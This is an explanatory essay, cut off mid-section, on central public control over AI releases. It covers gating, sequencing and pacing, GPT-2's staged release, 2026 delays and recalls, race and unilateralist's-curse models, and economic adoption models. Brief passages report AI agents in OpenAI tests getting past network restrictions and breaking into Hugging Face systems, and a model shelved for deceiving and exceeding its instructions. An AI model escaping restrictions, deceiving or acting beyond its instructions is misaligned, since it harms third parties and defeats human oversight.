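# Central control over which AI applications are released and when: the case for it and its costs

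## What central control of AI releases means

Central control of AI releases means that one public body decides which AI systems developers may offer to users, in what order, and how fast. For most of the field's history, developers have made those decisions themselves, testing each system as much as they saw fit and choosing when to release it. Supporters of central control worry that companies and governments, each afraid of falling behind, will release systems sooner than any of them would like. Critics usually object that a public authority would be slow, sometimes decide wrongly, and hold a great deal of power.

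To release a system means to open it to people outside the company that built it, whether a dozen security firms or the whole public. The two main ways are hosting the system on the developer's own computers, where users send it requests, and publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download and run. The difference matters greatly to an authority because, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out, a provider can monitor hosted use and cut it off, but nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them.

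### Gating, sequencing and pacing

Central control of AI releases can include gating, sequencing and pacing. An authority could hold each of these powers separately, but people often conflate them when they argue about release control. Gating is the power to approve or refuse a release. A release gate is a decision point that a model or application must pass before its developer may offer it to a given group of users, and the gatekeeper is the person or body that makes the decision. Sequencing means deciding the order in which applications are released, users get access or rules take effect. Pacing means limiting how fast a technology scales up or spreads, whatever the order.

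An office that judges each application on its merits as it arrives gates releases but does not sequence them. What Commey calls a defender-first window sequences releases without gating them. Selected defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, get a model some time before everyone else. This helps only if the defenders have their protection running before the public release and before attackers find another route to the same capability, such as a rival's model or stolen weights.

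Slowing AI development doesn't require officials to approve individual models either. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes several ways to slow US companies down. One would require them to spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving little for building stronger models. Another would let companies use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Though meant to slow development, this rule would also affect the order in which AI is put to different uses, since the public would probably get each model before the company could use it for AI research.

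The two demands also come from different campaigns. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) sorted the rival statements of late July 2026 and classed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under gating because he had called for mandatory safety testing. A day later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei has since endorsed pacing as well, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) treats the ideas separately, with testing and auditing as one proposed principle for legislation and limits on speed under two others.

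Advocates of pacing distinguish it from a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei rules out a halt to training and asks companies to take enough time to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to confirm that they are. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

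In these writings, pacing mostly concerns the development of stronger systems, which is a wider target than their release. Release controls don't cover what a company does with a model before it has outside users, and harm can start at that stage. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. No release decision was needed for the agents to reach those systems. Central control of releases therefore seems a poor tool against accidents of this kind, unless the authority also counts internal use as a release.

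### Models and applications

A model is the trained system itself, and an application is a product that someone builds on it for a purpose, such as tutoring schoolchildren or sorting patients in an emergency ward. Thousands of applications can use the same model, and whoever controls releases has to choose whether to judge the model or the applications.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes scoring an AI system for each specific deployment on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, with results that hold in one jurisdiction. The same model could then pass as a tutor but fail for use in an emergency ward. The paper compares this with certifying aircraft and approving medicines. The comparison is fair for applications but weaker for general-purpose models, because they aren't built for a known use as aircraft are. Anyone assessing such a model on its own has to guess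 at everything people might do with it.

Reviewing only applications also misses some threats. Somebody who wants to break into a power company's network can use the model directly and has no product to submit for approval. The right level of control therefore depends on the harm. If the danger lies in a capability that any user could use for an attack, the model itself has to require approval. For bad medical advice or unfair hiring, it makes more sense to review each application, although this requires far more decisions.

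### The instruments

An authority that wants to control releases has a fairly short list of tools. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparative assessment of governance capacity, looks for approval, licensing or filing requirements, for arrangements to suspend or withdraw a system, and for records that anyone has ever intervened. For the purposes of the argument five instruments matter most:

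- A licence is a permission that a developer must hold before it may release, and that the authority can refuse or revoke.
- Pre-release review gives outside testers a system ahead of its release date so that they can look for dangers.
- Staged access, or staged release, opens a system in steps, each step depending on what the last one showed.
- A temporary ban stops releases of some kind for a set period or until a stated condition holds.
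- A recall withdraws a system that people are already using, as happened on June 12, 2026, when, as Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reports, the US government made Anthropic pull its two most powerful models.

Staged access and recall both depend on someone keeping control of the weights. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a hosted service and then as a download. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, so the company could no longer stage access.

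A control can be stronger or weaker than its name suggests. A duty to register a product sounds much milder than a licence, yet the James Madison Institute, an advocacy think tank hostile to advance vetting, describes how China's registration process turned into a licensing regime in which the state can veto products. Other controls seem to govern release but include no authority to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish that authority from the ability to build and the ability to check, and observe that outside evaluators of AI companies can look and warn but can't stop anything. Pre-release review by such evaluators gives the developer useful information, but the developer still decides whether to release. To test whether a power to stop releases is real, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether anyone has used it or tried it out under independent observation, which is a good question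 to ask any authority that claims this power.

### Degrees of centralisation

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, define centralisation as the degree to which the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of AI issues sits under a single institution. They stress that it is a spectrum. World trade is highly but not entirely centralised under the World Trade Organization, while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements. They write about international bodies, so not all of their analysis applies to a national agency, but the idea of a spectrum does. For AI releases, it helps to divide this spectrum into several scales, because an arrangement can be centralised on one and decentralised on another.

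The first scale is the number of bodies that approve releases. If a developer needs approval from all of them, each extra body adds another veto and slows releases down. If approval from any one is enough, developers can look for the most lenient one, which scholars of institutions call forum shopping. Several bodies can also work against each other. Cihon and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons, which the treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged as replacements for older chemicals even though they are potent greenhouse gases. No authority stood above both the ozone and climate agreements to settle the conflict, and resolving it took decades and an amendment to the ozone treaty.

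The second scale is how much discretion the gatekeeper has to decide case by case. Requiring every leading company to reserve the same fixed share of its computing power for outside customers leaves little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project contrasts this with a system in which assessors estimate how much risk each company is running and the government sets a limit. It considers the second design better if done well, because a fixed share gains most of its extra time early on, when models are weaker and the time is less useful. But it concedes that relying on such judgements leaves more room for incompetence and for a government to punish a company it dislikes.

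Central control also varies in reach, the number of developers the decision binds. A rule may cover three frontier companies or every firm that releases a chatbot, and it may stop at the national border. When joining is voluntary, stricter rules tend to attract fewer parties. Cihon and colleagues cite the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose negotiators settled for few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A national authority can bind companies in its territory without such bargaining, but foreign developers remain outside its control, and any of them could be a substitute for the companies it binds.

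### Two things it is not

Under central control of releases, competing developers still build AI systems, and a release authority takes over only the decision to release them. This differs from a single national or international project that builds the most advanced AI itself. Such a project would concentrate power far more, because the same organisation would both build the AI and control its release, and it is the subject of a separate debate.

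Central control is also distinct from a common technical standard, which becomes part of it only when a gatekeeper makes meeting the standard a condition of release. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its own models, under which a model must never resist correction or shutdown, exceed its authorised scope, adopt goals that nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. If every company adopted this code, a developer whose model fell short could still release it at any time. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the shutdown rule is the right one for the machine, but that it leaves open who can shut a model down and who decides to do so.

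### GPT-2 and the use of time

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to use the timing of a release as a policy tool, without the involvement of any public authority. On February 14, 2019, it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages, and declined to release it. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was concerned that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, and called the decision an experiment that it was not sure was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to limit the number of organisations that could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what should follow.

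The plan took its final form only after the initial refusal. MIT Technology Review dates the label "staged release" to May, a few months later. That month OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the larger ones privately with selected partners, and in August it published one with 774 million. The full model came out on November 5, as The Next Web reported that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Over about nine months, OpenAI thus controlled which versions came out, who got access first, and how quickly the release proceeded.

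Findings from each stage informed the next. In a Cornell University study, people rated the credibility of the medium model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the August model's at 6.72 and the largest model's at 6.91. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company judged too low to rely on alone.

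It is harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm, because no one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released GPT-2 all at once. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, but that is equally consistent with the extra months having let people prepare and with GPT-2 never having been very dangerous.

The limits of the method are clearer. On the scales above, OpenAI was a single decider with complete discretion, but its decisions bound only itself. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Other developers voluntarily held back for a while. OpenAI noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model, and that teams at Hugging Face, the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted a similar staged approach. Then other developers released larger models during the autumn, so a determined user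 must have been able to get elsewhere most of what OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI finished its schedule anyway, saying it wanted to give the community a test case of a complete staged release.

Proposals to move part of the decision out of the developer's hands soon followed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the company for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) considered a milder option, a board attached to the company that might veto or delay a release. It reports that Google closed one such council a week after announcing it, and that nine of the eleven members of another, at the police equipment maker Axon, resigned when the firm announced plans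 for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. A company that can ignore or dissolve its board still controls the decision. The US government began to take that decision away from companies in the summer of 2026. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, a CNBC report from that July, described officials choosing who could use the newest American models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had made until then.

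A public gatekeeper can bind every developer in its territory, which OpenAI could not do in 2019. This matters most in a release race, where each developer releases sooner than it would if it knew the others would wait. But the gatekeeper's mistakes also affect everyone. It can allow a release whose harm exceeds its benefit (mistaken approval) or hold back one whose benefit exceeds its harm (mistaken delay). When does moving the decision from developers to one public body do more good than harm?

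## Why competing developers may release too early

The case for taking release decisions away from developers rests mostly on competition. A company may believe that three more months of testing would be better for everybody and still release now, because it expects its rivals to do the same. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by AI company employees that has 1,386 signatures, describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

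### What has to be true

The argument that competing developers may release too early depends on four premises. The first is that whoever releases first gains customers, revenue or a head start on the next model. The second is that waiting reduces harm. The third is that much of the harm falls on people other than the developer, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The fourth is that no developer can make its rivals wait.

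Harm to outsiders and rivalry are separate causes of early release, although they usually come up together. Even a monopolist would release too early if it collected all the revenue while other people bore part of the damage. Rivalry can cause early release even when a developer bears all the damage itself, because it may lose the market to a competitor if it waits.

Waiting reduces harm only if people use the time well. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But Eli Lifland of the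 AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model nearly ready. Each must decide whether to release it now or wait and test it further, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and represent everything each developer cares about.

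| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| **A releases** | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

In this example, developers A and B each choose whether to release an application now or wait. If B waits, A gets a payoff of 5 by waiting and 6 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 3 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whether or not B waits, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape than a release race, where each developer would wait if it could count on the others to wait. Here B's promise to wait wouldn't help, because A would release anyway and capture the market.

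With a penalty, p, for releasing early, a developer that releases while its rival waits gets 6 − p. If p is above 1, that is less than the 5 it gets by waiting, so joint waiting is stable, meaning that neither developer gains by breaking it. But if p is 1.5, a developer that expects its rival to release gets 1.5 by releasing too and only 1 by waiting, so joint release is also stable. Which outcome occurs depends on what the developers expect of each other. This is a true release race, and a credible assurance that both will wait could end it. If p is above 2, a developer does better by waiting even if its rival releases, so neither has to trust the other.

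The penalty could be a fine, a lost lawsuit or a loss of customers instead of a refusal at a release gate, provided it is large enough and hits only early releases. Refusing permission is like imposing an extremely large penalty. The authority doesn't have to work out the right size for a fine, but a developer with an unusually good reason to release early can't pay the fine and go ahead.

Real developers also face this choice repeatedly. A company could wait as long as its rival does, then release early in every later round if the rival breaks the pattern. With the payoffs above, a developer that releases early while its rival waits gains 1 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one, so it does better to wait unless it values each round at less than a third of the one before. This arrangement needs no outside penalty, but the companies must be able to see whether the others are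 waiting, and there has to be a next round. A company that thinks a single model could put it permanently ahead has little reason to wait.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-off race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

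A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a team can win by taking more risks.

In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team would want to change its choice on its own. The equilibrium is simplest to find when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the teams' enmity. But each of the n teams already had a 1/n chance of winning, so making that win riskier reduces the team's expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), or the teams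 choose full safety if that comes to more than 1. Below full safety, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which grows with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
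|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Enmity matters a great deal. If it falls by half, the five-team risks drop to 20%, 44% and 45%.

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and can be careful if it is strong. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the runner-up, or full safety if the lead is big enough. So in a close race it takes few precautions, however capable it is.

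More competitors usually increase the risk. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Adding teams can then reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team becomes less likely to win. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

Today's frontier companies probably come closest to the case with public capabilities and a small lead, since they can try one another's products as soon as these come out. The danger in the model comes from companies seeing each other's capabilities, whereas a truce requires them to see each other's precautions. An authority could in principle publish companies' precautions without revealing their capabilities.

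The direction of these effects carries over to commercial AI, but the percentages aren't forecasts. The model has a single prize and a single disaster that is equally bad for every team, and only the winner's precautions count. In commercial AI, releases come every few weeks, developers can usually correct them, and a careless runner-up can also do damage. The teams in the model cut corners even though they suffer the disaster along with everyone else, so the result doesn't depend on harm to outsiders. In the model, a release authority would set a minimum for s. If the minimum applied to every team, none would fall behind by meeting it, but a team beyond the authority's reach could still get ahead by taking fewer precautions.

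### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can also release too early without any rivalry. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each judges independently whether it is a good idea, the step is taken if even one of them thinks so. That actor is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

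Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly favouring it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so at least one releases in 41% of cases. A single decision-maker with the same error rate would release in 10% of cases. If the five decided by majority vote, a release would require at least three of them to be wrong, which happens in about 0.9% of cases.

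These figures support a joint decision over a single decider. Having one official decide cuts the error rate to a quarter, but a panel of five cuts it by a further factor of more than ten. The panel could sit inside a public authority, or the companies could vote among themselves, if they voted honestly and kept to the result. But if each of the five had a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly opposing a good release, they would block it in 41% of cases.

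These figures assume that the five developers make their mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistake together, the error rate is 10% whether any one of them can release or a majority must agree, so both the curse and the benefit of voting disappear. If they share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise, someone releases in about 25% of cases and the majority is wrong in about 5%. Some correlation seems likely in AI, because developers rely on similar tests. A panel whose members all read the same evaluator's report would be wrong much more often than 0.9% of the time.

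The curse is most serious for releases that nobody can take back, such as open weights.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held something back in the autumn of 2026, although in a one-off prisoner's dilemma no developer would wait alone. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that he said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and other projects. Anthropic delayed development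 rather than a release, but it faced much the same competitive pressure.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

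The estimate of 2 to 3 days probably depends more on the method of delay than on whether one company can slow the field by itself, since a company that postpones one training run while its researchers keep working loses little progress. For the same reason, the delay is weak evidence that companies will hold back when they would lose a lot by it. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. However, the estimate covers only the date when dangerous capabilities arrive, and six weeks of work on security could be valuable even if that date doesn't move.

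Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build stronger ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

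On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October, citing its own safety bar rather than a government order. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar' for Safety* that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

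OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can refuse a release under competitive pressure, but two circumstances made it easier. First, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two further models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*), so its customers already had something new. Second, an assistant that deceives its users is a bad product, and much of the harm would have fallen on OpenAI's own customers, which gave the company a commercial reason to hold the model back. It would be harder for a developer to hold back a model that served its users perfectly but also helped criminals attack strangers.

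Companies might agree to wait, but competition law is an obstacle. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver to allow such an agreement, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Less than a week after that report, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow development. According to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues…* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, the suit's best argument is that limiting technical progress can work like limiting output, and its weakest point is the lack of measurable harm to consumers so far. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse. The premise that developers can't bind their rivals therefore looks sound, but a government could change that by permitting and enforcing an agreement, without itself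 judging any release.

### Competition on safety

Competition can also make companies more careful, which Amodei calls a race to the top. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. A public example came in September, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

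Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have reason to build safer products, to the extent that customers want these and can tell which ones are safer. Customers notice when an assistant lies to them, but they can't easily see how well it resists a request for help with a biological weapon, and few would pay extra for that resistance.

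Mowshowitz also objects that, to influence its rivals in this way, Anthropic races towards superintelligence itself and pushes them to go faster, even though it could set the same example from second place. He considers the standard at the "top" far too low. Forethought leaves open whether competition does more good or harm to safety overall, which seems fair on the evidence so far.

### Liability and general rules

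If developers release too early because it costs them too little, courts could make them pay for the damage. In the two-developer game, suppose that an early release has a 10% chance of causing damage of 30. A developer that always has to pay in full faces an expected cost of 3, which makes waiting its best choice whatever its rival does. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the expected cost falls to 1.5, and the developers will wait only if they trust each other. If victims can prove it only a quarter of the time, the expected cost is 0.75, and the developers race to release early again. Liability also stops working for the largest disasters, since no company can pay more than it owns.

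Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, believes that existing law and the courts can handle dangerous AI products. The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, replies that if enforcement after the fact were enough, it would be hard to explain why so many bodies set standards in advance for things like building materials and electrical goods. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

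General rules could also slow every company at once without a central release gate. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any frontier company may use a much stronger model to improve its successors. A regulator could also fine companies that skip required tests. Forethought thinks it quite feasible for regulation to prevent the worst effects of racing between Western projects. However, it was arguing against merging those projects, and a release gate would be one way to regulate them while they stay separate.

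Unless somebody decides which releases are dangerous, a fixed rule treats a minor update the same way as a model that can attack power grids. Lifland therefore also supports giving the government the power to block releases. He sees "many huge problems" with this, and expects officials to make contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities on the public's behalf.

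## How quickly a single planner would let AI spread

A single planner deciding when each part of the economy may start using AI would not know how dangerous the technology is, even if it cared only about the public good. If it allowed AI everywhere at once, a danger might appear only after schools, banks and hospitals had come to depend on AI. If it waited, people would go without the benefits for longer. Several economists have modelled this choice, and their answers differ largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the danger.

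### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that works in all of them. The quality of the old technology grows at a rate gO and that of the new one at a faster rate gN, so the gap between them keeps widening.

The new technology may also bring a disaster, which in this model means serious harm in many sectors, for example through disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks. Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming. The planner gives it a probability μ, and if it is coming, the chance that it arrives in any given year is about λ. Once it arrives, each sector that uses the new technology causes yearly damage of δ times its output, where δ differs between sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that δ is at least 1, so every sector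 that can return to the old technology should. But each sector has a probability η of being stuck with the new one. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to get rid of language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimated odds that one is coming, μ/(1 − μ), by about 5% if λ is 0.05. A starting probability of 20% falls to 8% after 20 such years and to 3% after 40.

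The planner lets a sector adopt the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected yearly loss. With both measured as a share of what the sector would produce with the new technology, the condition is:

1 − e^(−q) > μλη × [e^(−q)/(ρ − gO) + (δ − 1)/(ρ − gN)]

Here q is the logarithm of the ratio of the new technology's quality to the old one's, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. The left side is the extra output. On the right, μλη is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The brackets contain everything a stuck sector would lose from then on. The first term is the output of the old technology, which the sector can no longer return to, and the second is the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces.

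Solving for δ gives a damage threshold, L:

L = 1 + (ρ − gN) × [(1 − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)]

A sector should adopt once L is higher than its own δ. L rises as the quality gap grows and the fear of disaster fades, so the least harmful sectors adopt first. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, because when μ is already small, halving it again roughly doubles the damage the planner can accept, so many more sectors adopt than after the first halving.

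### The calibration

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% with the old technology, a 20% initial probability of disaster, λ of 0.05, and a 50% chance of being stuck. The damage δ ranges evenly from 1 to 5, and both technologies start at the same quality. Some of these numbers have a loose empirical basis. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also wanted to cover lesser harms. For growth with the new technology, they try 2.6% and 3.8%, drawing on a 2023 McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation would add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to US growth.

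With new growth of 2.6%, the formula for L gives adoption dates from around year 18 for the first sectors to around year 43 for the last. With 3.8%, the first sectors adopt around year 9 and the last around year 59. The 3.8% technology is ahead until about year 22, when each would be in use in roughly 7% of sectors. By year 40, the 2.6% technology would have reached 78% of sectors and the 3.8% technology only 30%.

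A planner is slower to allow the better technology because the damage grows along with the technology's power. Take a sector with a δ of 3 in year 40. With 2.6% growth, adopting gains it 21% of its output a year, against an expected loss of 15%, so it should adopt. With 3.8% growth, the gain is 51% but the expected loss is 84%, so it should wait. If the sector gets stuck with the technology, its net damage is twice its output in every later year. With 3.8% growth, that damage grows almost as fast as the planner's 4% discount rate, so the discounted total over all future years is 1,000 times the sector's current yearly output, compared with 143 times with 2.6% growth.

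The least harmful sectors have a δ close to 1, so their damage barely exceeds their output, and growth in that damage hardly matters. For them, faster growth mainly makes the new technology worth adopting sooner. This is why adoption of a faster-growing technology starts earlier and finishes later.

The dates are very sensitive to the inputs. This table shows the years in which the first and last sectors adopt AI, using the same formula but changing one input at a time.

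| Change to the calibration | New growth of 2.6% | New growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 to 43 | 9 to 59 |
| New technology is 20% better at the start | 3 to 35 | 2 to 57 |
| 10% chance of being stuck, not 50% | 6 to 22 | 2 to 34 |
| Discount rate of 5%, not 4% | 14 to 36 | 7 to 32 |

The first change matters because Acemoglu and Lensman assume the two technologies start out equally good. Switching therefore brings little gain for years, even if the new technology is safe. Much of the 18-year wait comes from this assumption rather than from caution.

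With a discount rate of 5%, the result about faster growth disappears, and the faster technology finishes first. The original calibration uses a discount rate of 4%, which is very close to the growth rate of 3.8%. If growth exceeded the discount rate, the value of the future would be infinite and the formula would no longer work. This calibration therefore can't handle the upper end of the McKinsey forecast, which would mean growth of 5.6%.

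The result also requires damage to rise with the technology's capabilities. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), constant damage makes adoption much quicker, and faster growth speeds it up further. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output. Accordingly, the abstract of the published version (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) limits the claim to damages that are "large and proportional" to productivity. Proportional damage seems right for cyberattacks, since a more capable model can break into more systems. It is less obvious for harms that a fairly weak model can already cause, such as students letting a chatbot do their homework.

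The calibration is an illustration from 2023, not a recommendation of dates for 2026, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain its parameters are. Every row of the table shows the same general pattern, in which the planner starts with the least harmful sectors and speeds up as evidence of safety accumulates.

In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anybody uses it, even during the 18 years when no sector does. Real developers pay for better AI systems partly with revenue from the current ones, so a long wait would probably slow the technology down. Waiting would then have a larger downside than it does in the model, although the technology would also become dangerous more slowly.

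### Firms may adopt in the wrong order

Left to themselves, firms follow the planner's rule but count only the damage they bear. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that bear the square root of the total damage, so a sector with a δ of 4 acts as if its δ were 2. The last sector then adopts around year 31 instead of 43 with the slower technology, and around year 40 instead of 59 with the faster one.

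A government could correct this by taxing each sector separately, with each tax equal to the expected damage that the sector's firms ignore. In year 30, with growth of 2.6%, the most harmful sector would pay about 26% of its output. But to set these taxes, the government would have to know how much damage each sector might do and how much of it the firms would bear.

A uniform tax is simpler, but it delays every sector without changing the order in which they adopt. Sectors that bear the least damage themselves still go first, which works only if the sectors most dangerous to the public are also the most dangerous to their own firms. Acemoglu and Lensman give social media as a likely exception, since AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. If the two rankings are exactly opposite, the best uniform tax delays all sectors until the same date,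 around year 35 in the calibration with slower growth. The harmless sectors would then start about 17 years too late, and the most harmful ones eight years too early.

A ban on the most harmful sectors until a set date, with the others left free to choose, can change the order in which sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although the term more often means a supervised trial. They prove that, if firms in every sector ignore some of the damage, there is always a ban of this kind that does better than no regulation. This is because adoption still does more harm than good when a harmful sector would adopt on its own, so a short delay is an improvement. But a ban that lasts too long can be worse than none. Combining a ban with a uniform tax generally does better than either alone, because the tax can also slow down the sectors that remain free.

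This is a formal argument for sequencing, and it requires less of the authority than sector-by-sector taxes do, because the authority only has to identify the most harmful group and choose one date. But the argument depends on ranking sectors by harm alone. The model leaves out the usual informal reason for putting protective uses first, which is that early adoption in one sector can make others safer.

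### A speed limit for a regulator who knows less

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the firms and the planner all have the same information. In practice, a developer often knows much more about its AI system than any official. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), also by two MIT economists, examines what a regulator should do if it doesn't know what the firm has learned, or even how the firm learns.

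The firm in the model chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period, and it can't scale back down. Scale can mean how widely people use the technology or how far the firm has developed it. The firm can learn whether the technology is harmful in two ways. Learning by doing comes from scaling up, which risks permanently spreading something dangerous. Learning by waiting takes only time, as when a side effect takes years to appear, but it delays the benefits. The two can interact, because a later discovery may change how people interpret what they saw at a smaller scale.

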